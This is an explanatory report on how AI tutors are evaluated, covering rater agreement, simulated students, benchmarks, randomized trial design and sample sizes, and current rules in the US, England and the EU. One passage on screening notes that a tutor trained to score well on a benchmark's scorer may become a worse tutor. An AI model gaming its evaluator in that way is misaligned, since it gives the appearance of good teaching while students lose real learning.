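Two people applied these questions to 20 exchanges, and their average agreement was 0.76 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A language model agreed with them less, at 0.65 with one and 0.44 with the other. Niousha and colleagues still relied on the model to judge the rest of their 10,235 code submissions, since people could not have read them all.

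Kappa is stricter than percent agreement because it corrects for agreement expected by chance. Suppose two reviewers each approve 95 percent of a tutor's messages and give the same verdict on 94 percent of all messages. They would agree on 90.5 percent by chance alone, so kappa is only (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or 0.37. The reviewers agree that most messages are fine, but they often disagree about which ones are bad, and a developer needs to find the bad ones.

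Agreement between human and model reviewers also depends on what they are scoring. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), eight people with tutoring experience and a language model scored the same math replies. Their scores correlated at 0.79 for how caring a reply was, but at 0.54 for how useful it was. A model can apparently replace human reviewers more safely for judging tone than for judging usefulness.

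Reviewers have to read many messages to find rare errors. Human tutors in the first Eedi trial found five factual errors in 3,617 AI drafts, so someone who read 300 of those drafts would probably have found none. A reviewer who finds no errors in 300 messages can be fairly confident only that the true rate is below about 1 percent. At a 1 percent error rate, a tutor that sends 50 messages an hour would make a mistake every two hours on average.

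Experts seem able to spot bad practice material. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) asked 51 experts on the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, to compare lesson plans and practice problems from different AI tutors without knowing which tutor wrote them. Students who used the same tutors could press a button to dispute an answer. Tutors whose problems the experts preferred tended to have fewer disputes (rank correlation 0.77). Students disputed about 11 percent of the math answers from GPT-5.4 mini, the highest rate. Some of those students may have been wrong, but a high dispute rate is a good reason to check the answer key.

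### When a language model plays the student

Simulated students are cheap to use, and a developer can test two tutors on exactly the same confused student, which is impossible with real children. The results are useful only if the simulated student responds to teaching much as a real one would.

In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how well a language model can simulate students, using real conversations between middle school students and human tutors on Eedi. They gave the model each conversation up to a certain point, asked it to write the student's next message, and compared its message with what the student had written.

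Models that were only instructed to act like a student imitated real students poorly. They gave too many correct answers, asked for information too often and seldom went off topic. When the real student had made a mistake, GPT-4.1 made the same one about 2 percent of the time, and only 19 percent of the time when it was given a summary of how the student behaved in that same conversation. Real messages averaged about four words, while one version of the simulated student averaged eleven and a model wrote a polite, punctuated sentence where a real student had typed "yes".

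Some mismatch is inevitable, because nobody could predict a child's next message perfectly. Scarlatos and colleagues trained much smaller models on real conversations, and these came closer in style and behavior. But they still reproduced the student's error less than 10 percent of the time, and they made different students sound alike. For example, they did not reproduce the helplessness that some real students seemed to show throughout.

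*StudentSim* (2026) cites research in which teachers noticed similar problems, finding simulated students too attentive, emotionally flat and inconsistent. A strong model can also already answer questions on the material. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) describes research in which such models outperformed average students unless they were given guidance on how to play a weaker student.

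Real misconceptions tend to survive a first explanation, so a simulated student who drops one at the first hint would make almost any tutor seem effective. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) proposes testing whether a simulated misconception stays stable throughout the conversation. Without this test, a developer who trains a tutor on simulated students may teach it methods that work only on those students.

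According to *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), earlier research found that GPT-4 did not produce a plausible mix of student programming errors by itself, but could when researchers told it which errors were common and how often they usually occurred. Those descriptions require data from real students, which a developer with a new course may not have.

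Some tests don't need a realistic simulated student. For example, testers can have a model ask for the answer in twenty different ways to see whether the tutor reveals it, even if no child would be so persistent.

### Do the scores predict learning?

Few researchers have collected the data needed to answer this. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, examined 88 studies of tutoring with language models. About 86 percent had evidence on teaching quality or something stronger, but only ten measured human learning, and just one tested whether learning lasted or carried over to new material. Many of the others never set out to measure learning, but that leaves little data on learning to check the quality scores against.

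StudentBench is the best check so far. In it, 2,383 people, mostly college students, took a GRE practice test in math or verbal reasoning, spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, and then took a second test without help. AI tutoring raised scores by about 6 percentage points more than the videos did, and human tutoring by about 7. No group worked through practice problems without a tutor, so practice may account for much of the gain.

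Northcutt and colleagues also checked the tutoring transcripts for six features that earlier research associates with good teaching, such as asking students to explain their reasoning. The table shows some of the results:

| Tutor | Average share of the six features present | Gain in test score (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 89% | 12.6 points (9.8 to 15.4) |
| Opus 4.8, highest reasoning setting | 87% | 16.0 (13.7 to 18.4) |
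| GPT-5.5 Pro | 71% | 15.7 (13.4 to 17.9) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 15.4 (13.1 to 17.8) |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 66% | 12.1 (9.7 to 14.5) |
| Human tutors | 61% | 14.9 (12.4 to 17.3) |
| Unrelated videos | | 7.8 (5.8 to 9.7) |

Opus 5 had the most of these features but ranked tenth of 12 AI tutors on learning. Across all 12, the rank correlation between features and learning gains, based on the published figures, is almost exactly zero. Human tutors had the fewest features and did as well as most of the AI tutors. However, they spoke to students over video, and rules written for text may not suit speech well.

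The experts' rankings clearly separated most pairs of tutors on lesson plans and practice problems, with Anthropic's Opus models doing especially well. But a test for any difference in learning gains among the 12 tutors detected none (p = 0.755).

Teaching quality may still matter despite this result. Each tutor had only about 150 to 180 students, so the study could easily have missed a real difference of three points between two tutors (about 0.18 standard deviations of the students' gains), which would matter to a school. All 12 tutors were also fairly capable models with the same instructions, and an hour may be too short for better teaching to show. A study that included some very bad tutors might find a strong relationship between teaching quality and gains.

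Quality scores also miss things that affect how students work. A rubric applied to a transcript would not show that a student had spent much of the session waiting for replies. Median reply times ranged from 1.9 seconds for GPT-5.4 mini to 31 seconds for GPT-5.5 Pro. In math sessions, students who got faster replies wrote more messages, those who wrote more messages solved more practice problems, and those who solved more problems had larger gains. These are only correlations, and the faster tutors did not produce larger gains overall.

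Two studies of real courses are not encouraging either. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026) examined whether the amount of help a chatbot gave students predicted their later scores on exams taken without it. Measures of how often the chatbot solved the problem or gave only a little help explained at most an additional 0.7 percentage points of the variation in scores. What students ask partly determines how much help they get, so this is weak evidence about the effect of changing the tutor.

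Niousha and colleagues looked at what Berkeley students did after getting feedback on their code, but did not measure learning. Students were more likely to act on feedback that met the quality criteria, but for most criteria they were not much more likely to apply it correctly. Feedback that revealed the answer led to more correct changes, probably because students copied the answer. A developer who judged tutors by students' next submissions would therefore favor tutors that give answers away.

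Researchers also disagree about what to reward. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) notes that MathTutorBench and Google's LearnLM rubric both check whether a tutor reveals the answer. By contrast, one of the six features in StudentBench is a long message with a worked solution or calculation after the student has replied. Each approach could suit different students, since beginners often need a worked example, but a single score can't reflect this difference unless the scorer considers what the student knows.

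### Screening out bad tutors

These tests are still worth running because a tutor can fail them in ways that matter whether or not high scores predict learning. In the Turkish trial, for example, an afternoon of checking answers against a key would have revealed the plain chatbot's many mistakes, and a few simulated requests would have shown that it gave away solutions.

Passing these checks is much weaker evidence than failing them. The hint-giving chatbot in the same trial would probably have passed both, but it did not raise exam scores. A developer can use benchmarks to reject most of a dozen candidate tutors, but shouldn't expect them to identify the best of those that remain. Macina and colleagues recommend their benchmark for choosing models to study further, not as a replacement for studies of learning.

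Screening works best when it tests the finished product, with its own instructions and the school's own lessons, in conversations long enough to show whether the teaching gets worse. Some test problems should stay private, because developers can train a tutor on a public benchmark until its score rises. Macina and colleagues warn that a model trained to get high marks from their scorer may become a worse tutor.

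## What trial should come before large-scale use?

Before many students depend on an AI tutor, it should raise scores in a randomized trial that runs for a school year in ordinary classrooms. Detecting a gain of 0.10 standard deviations (SD) takes around 170 classes, so developers should first screen out weak tutors with a short pilot and a smaller trial of the feature they are selling. No rule in the United States, England or the European Union requires this sequence.

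### Four steps

| Step | Size | Stop if | Continue if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | A few classes, several weeks | The tutor makes serious mistakes, or most students rarely use it | Mistakes are rare and most students use it when they are stuck |
| Feature trial | About 1,000 students or more, several weeks | The feature lowers unassisted scores, or the result rules out a useful gain | Unassisted scores rise |
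| School-year trial | About 170 classes or more | There is no gain over usual teaching, or students lose something important | The gain justifies the cost |
| Monitored expansion | More schools each year | Use or scores fall well below those in the trial | Both hold up |

These cutoffs are judgments, and a school district could reasonably choose others. It should set its cutoffs before it sees any results, because someone who has already bought the software can consider almost any result good enough.

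The pilot is for finding mistakes and counting users. Low use is easy to detect early. If 15 percent of students would use a tutor, as at Maryland, a pilot with 200 students will usually give a figure between 10 and 20 percent. The students should come from several classes, since use can differ a lot from one teacher to the next. A pilot is nearly useless for measuring learning, because with 100 students in each group it could reliably detect only gains of about 0.40 SD or more. Developers should therefore ignore test scores, good or bad, at this stage.

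In the feature trial, everyone uses the same software, but only a randomly chosen group gets the feature, as in the Taipei trial of problem order. A good example is planned in England for 2027. According to the Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies*, the Behavioural Insights Team will compare three ways for 14- and 15-year-olds to review science: with an AI tool in guided mode, with the same kind of tool in standard mode, and without AI. If the guided mode is no better than the standard one, schools will know the guidance isn't worth paying extra for.

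Many feature trials will end without a clear answer. If the confidence interval includes a useful gain, the developer can run a larger trial or drop the feature, but shouldn't treat the result as grounds for wider use. Eedi sensibly calls the findings of its own first trial, which had 165 students, "signposts, not conclusions".

Expansion should also be gradual, because a program can get worse as it grows. Mindspark's gains fell when schools in Rajasthan had to share lab assistants. If more schools want the tutor than a district can supply in the first year, the district can choose the first schools by lottery and use those still waiting as a control group.

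England is already trying a shorter version of this sequence. In its national EdTech Testbed, up to 100 products will get rapid evaluations in schools and colleges. The Education Endowment Foundation's *New partnership with the Department for Education to build the evidence base* says the foundation will then spend £7 million on up to 15 randomized trials or other rigorous evaluations of the most promising products. This second stage is essential because if officials pick the 15 products with the best early results out of 100, some will have been lucky, and their gains should shrink in a second test.

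The British government is also working with eight companies on AI tutors that could eventually reach 450,000 disadvantaged students a year. *AI Classroom Tutors*, its description of the program, promises trials in schools and a set of benchmarks that models must pass first. It adds that the benchmarks are not yet meant to show schools which tools are suitable. The government is right to use them to screen models for trials instead.

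### What the school-year trial should measure

Before they have any results, researchers should publish a plan that states the main test, the groups they will compare and the students they will leave out. Otherwise they can choose the most flattering outcome later. If a tutor has no effect and researchers check ten unrelated outcomes, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will look statistically significant.

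The plan for the Tennessee trial of Khanmigo gets much of this right. In *Artificial Intelligence in Remedial Education* (2026), Oreopoulos and Low name two main outcomes, the MAP test and the state math test, and promise to discuss any difference between them. They also explain why they exclude certain schools, one of which had changed the makeup of its program grades after the random assignment. But the plan is dated May 2026, when scores from four of the five terms were already available. Oreopoulos and Low write that they chose the exclusions before analyzing outcomes, and there is no reason to doubt them, but readers would not have to rely on their word if the plan dated from the summer of 2024.

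The trial needs two control groups. One should use the same practice software without the AI, so that the tutor's effect can be separated from that of the exercises. The other should have the school's usual teaching, since that is what the software would replace. If both software groups outperform the usual-teaching group by the same amount, the school should buy the version without AI. If the AI group outperforms the other software group but does no better than the usual-teaching group, the AI has only made up for weak software.

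*Evaluation of Whizz Education* (Aston, Sahasranaman and colleagues, 2026) reports an English trial of an adaptive math tutor that children were supposed to use for 45 to 60 minutes a week on top of their usual math lessons. Any gain could therefore come from the extra practice time. Every school used the tutor in some year groups, and the control students came from the other year groups. No school went without the tutor, which probably makes it easier to persuade schools to take part.

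"Usual teaching" no longer means teaching without AI. The Education Endowment Foundation cites a survey in which two-thirds of British 13- to 18-year-olds said they used AI to support their literacy and learning. Researchers should ask control students about their AI use. If most of them already use ChatGPT for homework, the trial measures what an official tutor adds to ChatGPT.

The main test should be broad, and students should take it without AI. A state test is usually the best choice because a developer can't write it and nearly all students take it, so few scores go missing. For students several years behind, researchers should add a test that covers earlier grades, since Mindspark students made progress that their schools' exams did not detect.

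Students should also take at least one test some time after they last use the tutor. Of the three English trials planned for 2027, the science trial will test students one or two weeks after their review session, and a biology trial led by the University of Leeds will test them again after about three weeks. The third, of Gemini's Guided Learning for math homework, will last six weeks and end with a test in class. For a program that lasts all year, a short test after the summer vacation would be more demanding than any of these, and most schools already give one in the fall.

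The main analysis should estimate the intention-to-treat effect, which counts everyone whose class was offered the tutor, whether or not they used it. Researchers can also estimate the effect on regular users, but they should report it second and state the assumptions behind it. A company will usually prefer the larger of the two estimates, as Khan did with the Tennessee result.

Usage logs help explain the main result. If scores don't improve, a school needs to know whether students ignored the tutor, which might call for a different timetable, or used it and learned nothing, which might call for a different tutor. Besides total minutes, the logs should record how often students ask for help after a mistake and how often they ask for the answer.

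Results for different groups of students matter because a tutor can raise the average and still leave the weakest students behind, as Gemini may have done in Sierra Leone. But these results are much less certain than the average result. In a simple trial, detecting a difference of 0.10 SD between the gains of two equally sized groups takes about four times as many students as detecting an average gain of 0.10 SD. Oreopoulos and Low warn in their plan that a null result for a subgroup should not count as evidence of no effect. A surprising benefit for one group also calls for caution, especially if researchers looked at many groups to find it.

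Finally, the trial should measure harms as carefully as gains. Possible harms include less participation in class, fewer questions to teachers, worse work without AI and lower scores in subjects that lost time to the tutor. Liu and colleagues recorded the first two at Maryland, which makes their trial useful even though its findings on grades are not convincing. The plan should specify how large a loss would stop the expansion, because a developer who sets the limit afterward can nearly always find a reason to call the loss harmless.

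### How many students does it take?

A trial has to be large enough that a real gain will usually stand out from chance. Researchers normally aim for 80 percent power, which means an 80 percent chance of getting a statistically significant result if the tutor works as well as they hope.

Suppose chance decides which students get the tutor, with n students in each group. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error, or typical chance error, of √(2/n) standard deviations. To be significant at the usual five percent level, the measured difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors. If the true effect were exactly that size, bad luck would push the result below the threshold half the time. Adding another 0.84 standard errors raises the chance of success from 50 to 80 percent. The true effect must therefore be about 2.8 standard errors:

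effect = 2.8 × √(2/n)

Solving for n gives:

students per group = 2 × 2.8² ÷ effect² = 15.7 ÷ effect²

If tutoring raised scores by 2 SD, a trial would need only five or six students per group to detect it. For a gain of 0.10 SD, which is typical of successful school programs, each group would need about 1,570 students, and a gain half that size would require four times as many.

Most school trials assign whole classes, which makes matters worse. Students in the same class have the same teacher and often similar backgrounds, so their scores tend to be alike, and the 25th student in a class adds less information than the first student in a new one. The intraclass correlation measures this similarity. A value of 0.15 means that 15 percent of the variation in scores lies between classes and 85 percent within them. The number of students then has to rise by this factor:

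1 + (class size − 1) × intraclass correlation = 1 + 24 × 0.15 = 4.6

A class of 25 is worth only about five independent students, and the trial now needs about 7,200 students in each group.

Researchers can recover most of this loss by adjusting for earlier test scores, because much of the difference between students at the end of the year was there at the start and has nothing to do with the tutor. If earlier scores explain 70 percent of the variation, only 30 percent remains as noise, and the number of students needed in each group falls from 7,200 to about 2,200 (7,200 × 0.30). This is 87 classes per group, or 174 in all.

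| True gain | Students per group, assigned individually | Assigned in classes of 25 | In classes, using earlier scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 SD | 390 | 1,800 | 540 |
| 0.10 SD | 1,570 | 7,200 | 2,200 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,280 | 28,900 | 8,700 |

The assumptions are realistic. For the Tennessee trial, Oreopoulos and Low estimated an intraclass correlation of 0.095 and found that earlier scores explained 58 percent of the variation. Both figures are lower than the ones assumed here, but with classes of 25 they also give about 2,200 students per group.

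At the time of the plan, the Tennessee trial had 56 clusters, and Oreopoulos and Low calculated that it could reliably detect an effect of 3.8 percentile points (0.16 SD). They later found an effect of 1.3 points per term. Under the plan's assumptions, a trial of that size would miss such an effect about five times in six, though their final estimates were somewhat more precise than planned.

Even with 2,200 students per group, the 95 percent confidence interval extends about 0.07 SD on either side of the estimate. A result of exactly zero would rule out a gain of 0.10 SD but not one of 0.05, which could still be worth $15 a student. A district that wants to detect a gain that small needs four times as many classes or has to combine its data with other districts' results.

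Low use can make the trial needed to detect a tutor's effect impractically large. Suppose a tutor raises users' scores by 0.20 SD, but only 15 percent of students use it. The average gain across all students is then 0.03 SD, and on the assumptions above, detecting it would take about 24,000 students per group. This is the main reason to run a pilot first and fix low use before paying for a large trial.

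Adding a third group that uses the same software without AI would require another 87 classes. A cheaper design is to give the software to half of the 174 classes and randomly choose which students in those classes also get the AI tutor. Because these students share teachers, differences between classes largely cancel out. With about 1,080 students in each group, the trial could detect an effect of the AI as small as about 0.07 SD, and the comparison of AI users with usual teaching would be almost as precise as before. However, students could share the tutor with classmates who weren't given it. This design also can't measure benefits that depend on a teacher using the AI with the whole class.

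### What if the model changes before the trial ends?

Developers can object, with some justification, that a school-year trial always tests an obsolete product. The Khanmigo trial began in 2024 with a version from 2023, and Khan Academy was already replacing that version when the results came out in August 2026. Maryland's assistant ran on GPT-4o, which is far behind the best models of late 2026. Schools can no longer buy the product tested in either study.

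But much of what these trials found had little to do with the quality of the model. Students seldom asked for help, and a more capable model doesn't help students who don't use it. Researchers should therefore test design choices that will outlast any one version, such as whether the tutor or the student starts the conversation, whether the tutor gives answers, and how it chooses problems. The effects of these choices may still depend on the model. For example, students might be less reluctant to ask for help if they could talk to the tutor naturally. Old results are therefore useful for deciding what to test first in a new version, but developers still need to test it.

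Running a new trial after every update would be impractical, so developers need a rule about which updates count as major. They should run a new feature trial if an update changes who starts the conversation or when the tutor gives answers, or if a new model responds very differently from the old one to a fixed set of student questions. For smaller updates, repeating the checks for mistakes and revealed answers should be enough.

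The best reply to the objection is to keep experimenting inside the product, as Khan Academy does with Khanmigo. In one experiment, it gave the tutor a more readable record of the student's conversations and extended that record to the previous 24 hours. "Cognitive engagement" rose by 5.09 percent, and Khan Academy estimated a 99.4 percent chance that the change had helped. Adding sample problems to the tutor's instructions had no effect, and better links to follow-up material did not significantly change how often students got the next question right. Without these experiments, the developers might have kept both ideas because they sounded sensible.

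Such experiments are fast and cheap, but engagement and a correct next answer are poor measures of learning. In the NUMI experiment, a mastery rule made students work harder without clearly improving their scores a week later. The company also controls how its own measures work. Barshay reports that when students get a problem wrong and then redo it with Khanmigo's help, Khan plans to let them count it toward the five correct answers they need. This may well encourage students to use the tutor, but it will also make the target easier to reach, so a rise in the number who reach it would be weak evidence of learning.

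A company could test its tutor each year by keeping a small random group of classes on a version without AI and comparing state test scores. With 100,000 students on the platform, leaving 5 percent of them without the tutor would be enough to detect a gain of about 0.05 standard deviations, even if whole classes were assigned together. The results would arrive every summer and apply to the version students had just used. Until someone has shown that the tutor helps, nobody knows which group is better off. Some parents would still object that their children were missing out, and schools should tell parents about the experiment.

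### Release first or test first?

Khan Academy released Khanmigo in 2023 without knowing whether it would help, and Khan told Barshay in September 2026 that he doesn't regret it. He is confident that the early release did "no harm", because Khan Academy had worked to protect student data, keep conversations safe, prevent cheating and limit false information. He said Khan Academy had learned from the release and hoped the new version would help students more as a result. Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* makes a similar case for improving the product through real use.

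Part of this defense is sound. No laboratory study would have revealed how rarely middle schoolers write to a tutor over two years. Khanmigo also refused to give answers, which made it less likely to cause the kind of harm that the plain chatbot caused in Turkey. Students in the Tennessee program did slightly better than students in their schools' usual remedial math.

But the trial could not show that the tutor contributed to that gain. Also, Khan's precautions are about safety and honesty, and a tutor can meet all of them and still waste students' time. A school that spends a year on a product that does nothing loses the chance to try something better. Most importantly, Khan Academy could have learned just as much by offering Khanmigo in the first year to a randomly chosen half of the schools that wanted it. It would then have known by 2024 whether the tutor helped.

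By contrast, University of Maryland Provost Jennifer King Rice asked for a randomized trial before offering the university's assistant to all 40,000 students, a step Palmer describes as rare among universities. When the results were unclear, Rice decided against "simply turning this on" until the university better understood what students and instructors would need to make such tools work.

Maryland's approach of testing first is better in principle, but with only 30 instructors and so few users, its trial was unlikely to settle whether the assistant improved learning. Waiting also protected students less than it seems, since they could use ChatGPT anyway. The university would have learned more from a pilot to find out why students ignored the assistant, followed by a trial of a version that instructors had built into their courses.

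The amount of proof required should depend on what the tutor replaces. An optional homework helper needs good safety checks and a randomized comparison during its first year. A tutor that replaces a third of math lessons should first pass a trial lasting a school year, because students can't easily get those lessons back.

### What current rules require

In the United States, the main federal school law, the Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015, sorts evidence into four levels. "Strong" evidence comes from at least one well-run randomized trial with a statistically significant benefit. "Moderate" evidence comes from a study that compares similar groups without random assignment, and "promising" evidence from a correlational study that adjusts for differences between students. The fourth level requires only a research-based reason to expect a benefit and an effort to study the program's effects.

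Some federal money, such as grants for improving struggling schools, has to go to programs in the top three evidence levels. Most software purchases have no such condition. The levels are useful, but a company can truthfully advertise that its tutor meets the fourth before anyone has measured what students learned. The definitions also don't specify whether students may use AI during the test, how long after the lessons the test takes place, or whether the control group gets similar practice.

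England's standards are more specific to AI, but they concern safety. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) lists the standards a product should meet for schools to consider it safe. Suppliers should filter harmful content, protect personal data, record conversations, alert staff when a student may be in danger and test new versions for safety before release. These standards are guidance, though they refer to data protection and online safety laws that suppliers must obey.

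In one passage on evidence, the department says suppliers should not exaggerate what their tools can do and should support any claims with "robust and transparent evidence". It doesn't specify a randomized trial or a minimum gain, and many companies seem to be far from any such standard. *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'insufficient'* (Lucas, September 2026) reported that a government-funded pilot found most of the companies' product claims it examined "impossible to substantiate".

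The European Union's AI Act treats some uses of AI in education as high-risk, such as marking school exams (Euronews, *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, 2025). The Act also lists systems that evaluate what students have learned in order to steer their learning, which could cover many adaptive tutors. Developers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep records, allow human oversight and reach suitable levels of accuracy, but a tutor could meet all these requirements without teaching students anything.

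These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The European Parliament voted for the delay in June by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions (*Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2026). The Council, which represents the member governments, has also approved it, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The rules for stand-alone systems, including those in education, will now apply from December 2, 2027.

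Safety rules can also conflict with the evidence on learning. Under the English standards, tutors should not show complete worked examples by default, and should reveal a full solution only after the student has made a genuine attempt. This should reduce copying, but it could hold back beginners, who often learn more from a worked example. The standards also discourage avatars and characters that suggest a tutor is a person, but the lead researcher on the Goblins study thinks a talking cartoon of the teacher helped engage students. The department may be right to put emotional safety first, but it could measure any loss of learning by using the Testbed to compare versions of the same tutor with and without a worked example at the start.
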